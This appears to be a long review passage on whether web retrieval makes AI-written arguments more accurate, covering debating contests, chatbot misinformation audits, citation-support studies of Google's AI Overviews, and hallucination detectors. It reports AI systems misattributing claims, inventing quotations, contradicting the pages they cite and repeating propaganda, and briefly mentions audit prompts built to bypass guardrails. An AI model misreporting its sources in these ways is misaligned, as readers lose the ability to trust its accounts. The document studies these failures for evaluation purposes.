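The human texts ranked last, but this is weak evidence that models with a search engine argue better than experts. The texts began as comments by Reddit users. Before the raters saw them, a language model restored their punctuation and capital letters. Llama 3.1 70B then cut them from an average of 30 sentences to five, and the researchers edited them down to three.

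A 30-sentence argument can lose its examples and most of the writer's personality when it is shortened this way. The researchers also shortened the original posts, from 16 sentences to three, so some human replies may have answered a point that no longer appeared. The models wrote their replies for the shortened posts and the three-sentence limit. In Counterfire, where the human replies had not been shortened this way, readers preferred them to the models' replies.

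### Official documents against hate speech

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* gives clearer support for retrieval in a test on counterspeech. Its system retrieved evidence from 32,792 United Nations and European Union documents instead of the open web. For each hateful message, the system found three relevant paragraphs, summarised them and had a model write a reply of at most two sentences. Twenty-six people rated replies that four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote to ten messages with and without the documents. The table gives the averages for the four models.

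| Rating | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, from 1 to 3 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Factuality, from 1 to 3 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| Cogency, from 1 to 3 | 2.29 | 2.47 |
| Share of ratings that called the reply effective | 53% | 69% |

Relevance barely changed, probably because it was already high. Factuality improved most, but replies score higher on that scale for adding facts as well as for getting them right. Reasoning improved less, and hardly at all for Llama (from 2.49 to 2.53).

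Raters who belonged to one of the targeted groups called 43% of the replies written without documents effective, compared with 53% among other raters. With documents, the figures were 68% and 71%. The groups of raters were small and uneven, but the result suggests that specific facts matter most to the people a reply is meant to defend.

The researchers also used a language model to estimate whether the retrieved text supported or contradicted each reply. For GPT-4o mini with the best search method, the average probabilities were 31% for support, 4% for contradiction and 65% for neither. Much of what the model wrote therefore didn't clearly follow from the retrieved text, and this check can't show whether that material was sound reasoning or invented facts.

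Using official sources avoids false claims from blogs but leaves gaps in coverage. The collection held 8,040 UN documents on women but only 164 on LGBT+ people. Its formal language may also sound out of place on social media.

### Telling a model to use only the evidence

A prompt can include an instruction to use only the supplied documents. If models always followed it, whoever chose the documents would also control which facts the argument could contain. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which models fell far short of following such an instruction.

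Each program debated a simulated user, who defended a claim from r/ChangeMyView for up to five turns. The program had to search a collection of about 300,000 short arguments and reply in no more than 60 words. The organisers adapted four yes-or-no criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation:

- quantity: the reply contains at least one argument, and no more than one attack and one defence;
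- quality: the reply can be deduced from the retrieved arguments;
- relation: the reply fits the conversation and opposes the user;
- manner: the reply is clear and precise.

Two teams took part. The table shows the share of replies that met each criterion for some of their systems and for the organisers' baseline, which copied the best match from the collection.

| System | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
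|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 17% | 82% | 84% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 26% | 74% | 67% | 65% |
| Baseline | 35% | 100% | 32% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in five steps | 70% | 2% | 86% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41% | 31% | 87% | 9% | 42% |

The winner, GPT-4.1, wrote clear replies that answered the user, but only 17% of them followed from the arguments it had retrieved. The baseline copied a retrieved argument, so its replies were fully grounded but rarely fit the conversation. A reply that fails the quality criterion may still be true, because the model may have added a true fact from its training, but readers can't verify that fact from the retrieved arguments.

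Human experts judged 20 randomly chosen debates. The percentages in the table appear to come from these judgments, because their averages across all eight systems match the experts' overall rates. This matters because none of the automatic judges that the teams submitted did better overall than a judge that answered "yes" to every question.

Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude the same prompt, printed in full in *DS@GT at Touché*, which supplied ten retrieved arguments and included the instruction "Base your arguments strictly on the given evidence." Across the six models they entered, the share of replies that met the quality criterion ranged from 2% for GPT-4o to 31% for Claude Opus 4. They did not test the prompt without that instruction, so it may have helped a little, but it plainly didn't confine the models to the evidence.

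The prompt may have made the instruction hard to follow, because it also called for facts, examples or data, and the collection consists largely of brief opinions. One entry calls pineapple on pizza "an insult to the Italian origins of pizza". Any data to support such an opinion has to come from elsewhere. The prompt also banned citations, so readers could not tell which statements came from the collection.

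Choosing the evidence more carefully did not solve the problem. In *SINAI at Touché*, Vallecillo-Rodríguez, Martín-Valdivia and Montejo-Ráez (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B plan its tone and strategy, write up to three queries, select the best arguments for each, narrow them down to three and then reply. Overall, this small model beat four of the six larger ones, and 86% of its replies were relevant, but only 2% followed from the arguments it had selected.

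*Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)*, the organisers' slides by Gohsen, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues (2025), lists further failures. Some programs conceded with "you are right" when a claim was too hard to argue, as in a debate about whether the earth is flat. Others worded their replies as disagreement but argued for the user's side. Conceding counts as a failure in a debating contest, but it may be the honest response when all the good evidence supports the user.

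The competition has no results for newer models. The four tasks announced in *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) do not include debating.

### Turning documents into an argument

A model can also use the documents it retrieves and still argue badly. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of writing the next speech in a formal Chinese debate. One used a language model alone, and another added retrieved excerpts from 1,000 earlier debates to the prompt. A third, Agent4Debate, divided analysis, evidence gathering and rebuttal among several instances of a model.

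The researchers' own system, R-Debater, searched the earlier debates too, but it also looked for gaps in the opponent's logic and picked excerpts that showed good reasoning of a suitable type, such as an argument from cause or example. It then revised the speech until a model judge accepted it. Twenty members of a university debating association chose the best of the four speeches.

| Method | Automatic fact score with GPT-4o, from 0 to 1 | Debaters' choice |
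|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.226 | 7.9% |
| Excerpts added to the prompt | 0.609 | 0% |
| Agent4Debate | 0.631 | 15.8% |
| R-Debater | 0.627 | 76.3% |

Adding excerpts nearly tripled the fact score but left the logic score almost unchanged (0.940 without excerpts and 0.939 with them), and the debaters never chose the speeches with excerpts as their favourite. Since they named only their favourite, this doesn't prove that the excerpts made the speeches worse. The percentages would also fit a total of only 38 choices. Still, R-Debater won easily with about the same fact score, so its advantage must have come from how it used the material.

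A speech with a high fact score may still be inaccurate. The score is higher when a speech cites relevant and credible information, but the excerpts came from other debaters, who may have been wrong.

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) tested a similar approach on newer models such as GPT-5 mini. The system predicts what the audience believes, then plans the argument point by point and searches the web for the points that need evidence. For example, when arguing that self-driving cars have safety algorithms, it predicted that sceptics would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so it defined the term before describing features such as automatic emergency braking.

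When GPT-5 mini answered posts from r/ChangeMyView, a model judge scored ARGUS at 3.99 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.68 for a simple prompt. But a method in which the model only criticised and revised its own draft scored 3.94, and on another set of topics it scored slightly higher than ARGUS (4.08 versus 4.03), so revision may explain much of the gain. Hu tested ARGUS without its audience model, its plan or its revision step, but never tested it with only the search removed.

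Arguments that devoted more of their points to evidence were only slightly better at persuading a simulated sceptic, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.17. Hu also found that model judges put more weight on dense evidence, while human readers also valued storytelling and a natural tone. A study that relies on a model judge may therefore exaggerate how much retrieval improves an argument for people. Retrieval also cannot find good evidence for an assigned side that contradicts well-established facts.

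### Finding the right documents and checking the result

Even a model that sticks to its documents depends on what the search returns. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2025) tests search on 98 topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies and cites sources. The test includes about 6,500 of these sources. A search for the case in favour of a policy should find the documents that ProCon's writers cited on that side.

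Only 19% of the top ten results from an ordinary keyword search met this standard. When GPT-4o mini was told to reorder the results with supporting documents first, the share rose to 33%. About 21% came from the opposing side's sources, and the rest came from other topics. Reordering helped less for the case against, raising the share from 25% to at most 29%. The test may be too strict, since a document can be useful even if ProCon's writers did not cite it. But a model given these results still has to separate the useful documents from the rest before it can argue from them.

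Dhole and colleagues also tested whether model judges detect when an argument contradicts its sources. They had GPT-4o replace 5 or 20 sentences in human-written arguments with statements that conflicted with those sources. Twenty sentences make up about 63% of an average argument.

The judge's score for agreement with the sources depended on its instructions. With one prompt, the score fell from 0.778 to 0.224 after 5 replacements and to zero after 20. With a longer prompt, which also asked the judge to rate each document and 15 aspects of quality, it fell only from 0.979 to 0.729 after 20 replacements. Yet the longer prompt produced the quality ratings that agreed best with people's. A judge can therefore be relatively good at predicting which arguments people will rate highly and still give a high agreement score to one that mostly contradicts its sources.

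### Ratings, accuracy and belief

None of these experiments had human fact-checkers compare the accuracy of a model's claims with and without retrieval, and none measured whether retrieval changes readers' beliefs. The raters judged how factual or effective a reply seemed, and the sceptic in Hu's experiment was another language model.

Raters' votes for "effective" can be a poor guide to how well replies work online. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* cites a large field experiment on Twitter by Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, in which replies that a model had tailored to hateful posts could be ineffective or backfire. That experiment did not test retrieval.

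Retrieval may still make arguments more persuasive because it tends to add factual claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues linked to larger changes in opinion. But retrieving documents full of errors might have the same effect.

A direct test would randomly assign readers to replies written with or without retrieved documents, keep the replies equal in length, and measure readers' beliefs before and after reading. Fact-checkers would check the claims without knowing which replies had used a search. Some searches should return false or one-sided pages, because a chatbot that searches the open web will find those too.

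## Where retrieval fails in deployed chatbots

A deployed chatbot searches the open web, and nobody checks the pages before the model reads them. Auditors have measured errors in both the search and the writing, but they rarely test the same chatbot with search turned off, so their error rates seldom show whether retrieval helped.

### False stories in the search results

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news. Its researchers ask about each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to bypass guardrails (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025). In August 2025, ten major chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles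 in One Year*, 2025).

During that year, developers gave the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer requests. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes made them more accurate on some prompts but also amplified misinformation. The share of prompts they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The following comparison of the two audits assumes that every remaining response debunked the claim.

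| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots therefore both corrected and repeated more false claims than before. When they did answer, they were less reliable on average, but the decline was smaller than the headline figures suggest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of web access, because the chatbots also answered more questions, and the models and news stories had changed.

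Scores for individual chatbots are based on very few answers. The Decoder reports that Claude did best in August 2025, with an error rate of 10%, followed by Gemini with 16.67%. Each chatbot was tested on ten claims with three prompts per claim, so Claude gave three wrong answers out of 30 and Gemini gave five. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

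NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 test that gives a more favourable picture and compares chatbots with ordinary search. NPR, a US broadcaster, and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. They put these to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure. A page of search results failed if the only relevant links repeated the story uncritically.

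The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed to challenge a story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). The comparison favored the search engines in one way, because a page passed if it had one sound link, even one that users would rarely click. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse. With only 15 stories, a few unusual ones could also have affected the result.

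The 7% in this test and the 28% in NewsGuard's January audit differ partly because they are defined differently. NPR used no malicious prompts, and its 7% excludes muddled answers. About a quarter of the chatbots' answers fell short of a full debunk.

Meta AI gave a muddled answer when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The real source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

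The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and failed to challenge false stories more often than ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for. Bing no longer generates summaries for the questions it failed that NPR shared with Microsoft.

### How much propaganda sites matter

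Some false pages come from organised campaigns. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, June 2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated invented stories from a network of fake local news sites in a third of their responses. A former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow created the network, and the chatbots cited its sites as authoritative. Propagandists have since used AI to write more articles, and The Decoder describes Russian networks that target chatbots.

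An audit built from propaganda stories measures how chatbots answer questions about those stories, but not how often people ask them. Google told NPR that such questions are rare. NPR found that AI-generated answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as ordinary search results. This suggests that the problem comes largely from the web and that chatbots are not especially easy to manipulate. Claude cited such sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, but a lack of reliable coverage of some stories could have caused both the citations and the failures.

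A shortage of reliable pages may matter as much as an abundance of false ones. Researchers including Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, tested models on false stories with little credible coverage. According to Abu-Fadel, the models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. The fact-checkers' articles may not explain the whole difference, because fact-checkers may choose more prominent stories, which other reliable outlets also cover.

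Chatbots can also give misinformation about a claim after a fact-checker has published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after it had written about them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times.

Chatbots do worse in some languages than in others. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-responses as failures. Sources can also slant an answer without adding a falsehood. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Controlled media could influence a model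 through its training text as well as its search results, so restricting the search to reliable sites might not remove the slant.

### Questions that lead the search astray

When a user's question assumes something false, retrieval can return pages that support it. Search systems for language models usually rank pages by how close they are in meaning to the question. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks how it stops tumours. The closest matches may be articles promoting the cure. A model that tends to agree with users then receives documents that also support the mistake.

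Liu and colleagues propose ranking documents by whether they lead a model to the right answer despite a misleading question. They rewrite each training question in several misleading ways, such as "As the shortest peak in the entire Himalayan range, how tall is Mount Everest?" A document's score is then:

score = misleading versions answered correctly with the document / all misleading versions tried

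If a page about Everest leads the model to the right height in four versions out of five, the page scores 0.8. Running this test on every page during a live search would take too long, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the score. Their system can also decline to answer when no page scores high enough. It outperformed strong conventional ranking methods on misleading questions. But training it requires questions with known answers, which makes the method harder to apply to disputes over policy or values.

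Deployed chatbots resist some false premises. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six corrected the question. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

A chatbot can also reject a true premise. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the broadcasters in the EBU study asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini told two of the broadcasters that this was a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. A chatbot that challenges more premises therefore needs good evidence that they are false.

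Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, advises users to ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better. His advice comes from experience, and NPR's test did not measure its effect.

### Pages that lack the answer

A search can also return accurate pages that don't answer the question. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a search for a question about a band returned a page about a film of the same name. The paper also compares how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered 500 questions from each of six standard tests with and without passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

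| Test | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 17.4% | 38.2% |
| PopQA | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| TriviaQA | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| HotpotQA | 16.8% | 25.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| StrategyQA | 63.2% | 62.6% |

Retrieval roughly doubled the score on NQ and PopQA, which mostly ask for a single fact. It made no real difference on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require common-sense reasoning. The score there fell by 0.6 percentage points, or three questions out of 500.

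Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several pages, and most answers were still wrong even with retrieval. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a system may first have to learn who directed it. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that a single search based on the original question cannot use what the first page reveals. Adding more pages to the prompt doesn't fully solve this, because models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long text.

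Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with a debate between copies of the model. One copy defends the current search queries, another proposes better ones and a third decides. Then one copy answers from the retrieved pages, another starts from what it learned in training, and a judge picks the final answer. This raised the score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 14.8% to 28.8% and on StrategyQA from 62.6% to 69.2%. Some of the gain probably comes from the debate itself, since a debate without retrieval scored 18.2% and 66.2% on the same tests.

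Newer products can run several searches for one question, and Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes do. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which questions are hard for a simple retrieval system than of how often current chatbots fail. It also measured short answers, while an argument about rent control, for instance, may need evidence on both prices and housing supply.

### Good sources misreported

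The EBU study tested how assistants use generally reliable news sources. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact.

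They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links and claims that the cited page did not support. Significant errors of fact or quotation affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably because 72% of its answers had sourcing problems, compared with 24% or less for the others. The four assistants had similar rates of factual and quotation errors, from 18% to 22%.

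Some answers contradicted the page they cited. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and apparently invented two other quotations.

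In other cases the assistant treated outdated or satirical material as current, serious reporting. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence in a serious answer about Elon Musk. A publisher's reliability is therefore not enough to establish that a page is current or meant seriously.

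The study is a limited measure of ordinary use because asking for one broadcaster's material may have kept an assistant from using a better page elsewhere. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they worry that AI answers draw readers away from their sites. They did not test the assistants without web search, so the 20% could be higher or lower than the same models' error rate without it.

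Answers to the BBC's own questions had improved since an earlier round in December 2024. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so this change is unlikely to explain the improvement. The models tested in 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now several generations old.

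### Citations that do not support the sentence

Fortune (2025) reported on a Columbia study in which AI search tools invented links and cited copied versions of news articles. More recent audits have checked whether the pages behind real links support each claim.

The largest study covers AI Overviews, the summaries that a version of Gemini writes for Google's search page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. They had a model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. They counted a claim as unsupported if the pages didn't mention it, contradicted it or gave conflicting information about it. They found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported, including 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. One summary said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon,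 but its source said that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

The 11.0% rate is probably too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media posts and videos, which some summaries also cited. If these posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly flagged because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

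Webb (2026), of the AI company Oumi, reports a much higher rate in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi tested the same Google feature at the request of the New York Times, but used difficult factual questions and a stricter comparison.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions |
| Summaries checked | 7,491 | 1,609 |
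| Text compared with each claim | Whole cited pages | Only the cited passages |
| Claims per summary | About 13 | About 3 |
| Claims supported | 89% | 67% |
| Summaries with every claim supported | 42% | 39%, counting only correct answers |

The two audits report different figures for individual claims but similar figures for whole summaries, because a longer summary has more chances to include an unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier evaluations of models with web access that found rates of 50% to 90%. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted claims or whole answers.

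An unsupported claim may still be true. In Webb's audit, 91% of summaries answered the question correctly, but more than half of those included at least one unsupported claim. Oumi sells tools for building the kind of checker it used, so it has an interest in finding unsupported claims.

TechSpot reports that in Google's internal testing, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without Google Search, compared with a 9% error rate for its retrieval-based summaries in Oumi's test. Retrieval may therefore have prevented many wrong answers, but the two tests may have used different questions and definitions of error.

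Answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often. On 158 questions that Oumi put to both versions, the share of correct summaries rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their cited pages fell from 52% to 38%. The newer model may rely more on its training and less on the retrieved pages, but Oumi did not test this explanation.

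Citations were more reliable on some sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of claims about politics. Google showed summaries for 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches, so the political result may reflect easier questions. In a test by Common Sense Media, however, Google's AI search features treated forums and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions, and gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

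In Xu and colleagues' larger sample, Google's summaries cited more credible sites than the search results beside them. Social media and other sites with little editorial control made up 14% of the summaries' citations, compared with 41% of the links on the first page. But a cited site's credibility had almost no relation to whether it supported the claim (a correlation of about 0.045), so Google probably can't remove most unsupported claims just by choosing more credible sites.

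## What monitoring catches and what it misses

Google's summaries show that a model can search the web, cite credible pages and still write sentences those pages don't support. A publisher can try to catch such sentences afterwards by using software to look up each factual claim or compare the answer with its source documents, or by having a second language model or an editor review the text before publication. A warning can also put readers on guard. In the library dispute, any competent check against the town's records would catch the false claim that visits have doubled. The reply about e-books and last March is harder to catch because both its statements are true.

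### Comparing an answer with its documents

Researchers test many detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six models from 2023 wrote using supplied documents. Human annotators marked the words that the documents didn't support. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several detectors on 2,700 of these answers, 35% of which contained unsupported content.

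Their own detector, a probe, uses a language model only as a reader. The model processes the documents, the question and the answer without writing anything. The probe averages the numbers that one of the model's middle layers computes for the words of the answer, compresses the result to 512 numbers (x), and calculates:

P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training on 15,090 labelled answers sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe needs only the finished text, so it can check answers from closed models such as GPT-4.

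Rathmayr and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best probe scored 0.894, or 0.924 when averaged with a program that marks unsupported phrases. When they asked the same reader models whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the best score was 0.728 and the worst was below chance. They tried only one prompt, so better wording might have narrowed the gap.

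The probe did much worse on the two OpenAI models in the test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which made errors in only about 10% of their answers. Its F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on these two models. Part of the reason is that errors were rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones:

| Faulty answers per 1,000 | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
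|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 280 | 65 | 81% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 40 | 32 | 96 | 25% |

So as models become more accurate, a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms, even if the detector gets no worse. About 4% of GPT-5.6 Terra's claims about British politics were inaccurate. At that rate, three in four of this detector's flags would be false alarms.

Tests with planted errors can greatly overstate how well detectors work. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on errors that a model had made on request, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made naturally. Some of the natural errors came from the researchers' own test, TRIVIA+, which includes documents of up to 94,000 characters. They chose questions that one model seemed likely to have answered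 wrongly, so TRIVIA+ may be harder than ordinary use. They also found that asking a language model for a verdict worked about as well as more specialised methods. The poor verdicts in Rathmayr and colleagues' experiment may therefore be largely due to its small models and single prompt.

Some detectors count similar wording as support. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, linked each sentence of an answer to passages with a similar meaning and treated unlinked sentences as suspect. For GPT-4, faulty answers scored as better supported than sound ones. One answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, contained unsupported material but got a perfect score because it closely followed the wording of the passages. Only about 4% of GPT-4's answers were faulty, or about six in the test set, so the reversal could be due to chance.

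Other methods check where an answer's content came from. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) match each name, number and noun phrase to the documents, then check whether the match holds after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence. Hu and colleagues trace which earlier words most influenced each part of an answer. Unsupported parts tend to depend more on what the model has just written and less on the documents. This method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give for their best models. Both teams tested their detectors on answers from old Llama models.

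Newer models also vary widely in how well they detect hallucinations. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a few did well, but most were only 50% to 70% accurate in Chinese and English. Stronger models more often expressed uncertainty about invented people or things, while some smaller ones gave a definite verdict.

### Checkers that disagree

The measured error rate also depends on the checker. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same answers, which Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 models had written from scientific papers. Each checker rejected a different share of the citations as unsupported, from about 3% to about 18%. To find out why, they compared the checkers with human labels on 208 pairs of claims and passages. The table shows three of the checkers.

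| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strict checkers reported higher error rates mostly because they rejected good citations. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad, with agreement of only 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 means that two checkers flag exactly the same ones. Some of the difference between the two audits of Google's AI Overviews may therefore come from the checkers rather than the summaries.

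Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect checker safely. People first label a set of unsupported citations, and the checker scores each one, with lower scores for weaker support. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the publisher sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and finds the score in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The publisher then flags every new citation that scores at or below this value. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. On average, the rule will catch at least 90% of unsupported citations if the new ones resemble the labelled ones. The rule does not limit false alarms, so a poor checker would reach the target by flagging many good citations too.

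Human raters don't always settle a disagreement between automated checkers. *EJAI* (2026) describes a civic AI system for questions about data centres and environmental justice. GPT-4o flagged 7 of 185 claims as unsupported, while another judge, Astra, flagged 25. Two human raters had both accepted 15 of the 18 claims that only Astra flagged. Astra flagged 11 of these 15 over the scope of the claim. It may have been too strict, or the raters may have overlooked claims that went further than their sources.

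A useless system can also score high on faithfulness. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question will score 100%, since it never says anything unsupported. When prompted not to make things up, ChatGPT-5-mini scored very well on faithfulness in the same conditions in which it failed to find the requested facts.

### Why checking each claim misses selection

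Automated fact-checkers usually process a text in four steps:

1. Split the text into separate factual claims.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports it.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The simplest score is the share of claims that are accurate. When every claim is true, leaving one out cannot lower this score. The reply about e-books and last March gets 100% (2/2), and the checker never looks for the fall in visits because the reply doesn't mention it. Adding that visits have fallen by a fifth in five years would keep the score at 100% (3/3) but give readers a very different impression.

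Methods that check claims separately also miss misleading changes in their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using summaries of books and television episodes. A model rewrote each summary with the same events in a different order, which could make an effect look like a cause. In one example, Mike's violence came before Amy's outing with another man, but the altered version implied that the outing had provoked it. FactScore, which checks claims separately, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.64 when it judged the whole text.

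Checking the order of events as well as each claim worked better than checking claims alone. This works for a summary because the original text supplies the correct order. It would not reveal a missing fact. The judge models used in the test are also now old.

Model judges often fail to detect missing material too. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges accepted 78% to 99% of worked solutions with a required step deleted. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but fewer than 5% of those with a missing step. The judges were not explicitly told to check that every step was present, and such an instruction might have helped.

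To detect a misleading selection of facts, a checker has to find relevant information outside the text, predict what readers will conclude, and decide whether the full evidence justifies that conclusion. This is easier when the full evidence is already available. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), for example, studies news previews that are accurate but mislead because they omit something important from the article.

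*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) tests how much of this job models can do without the evidence, using 2,216 fact-checked public messages, many by politicians. Among the messages labelled by their main way of misleading, only about 16% relied mainly on fabrication. Unsupported inference (25%), exaggeration (23%) and omission or selective presentation (18%) were all more common. One message gave accurate figures for changes in US poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, but encouraged readers to credit or blame the presidents' policies, with too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes.

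Five models received each message with a short description of its context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. They were good at predicting what a reader would conclude, with between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matching the reference. They were much worse at identifying how a message misled, where the best average F1 across the categories was 0.52. Claude Fable 5 did best on both tasks. A likely reason for the gap is that a model can often infer the intended conclusion from the message alone but needs outside facts to know whether it is justified.

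Only 63 of the messages were not misleading, so the test is a poor measure of how often models would wrongly label such a text misleading. Fact-checkers' archives generally have this imbalance. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking and don't publish every investigation, so claims they have found to be false or misleading are overrepresented.

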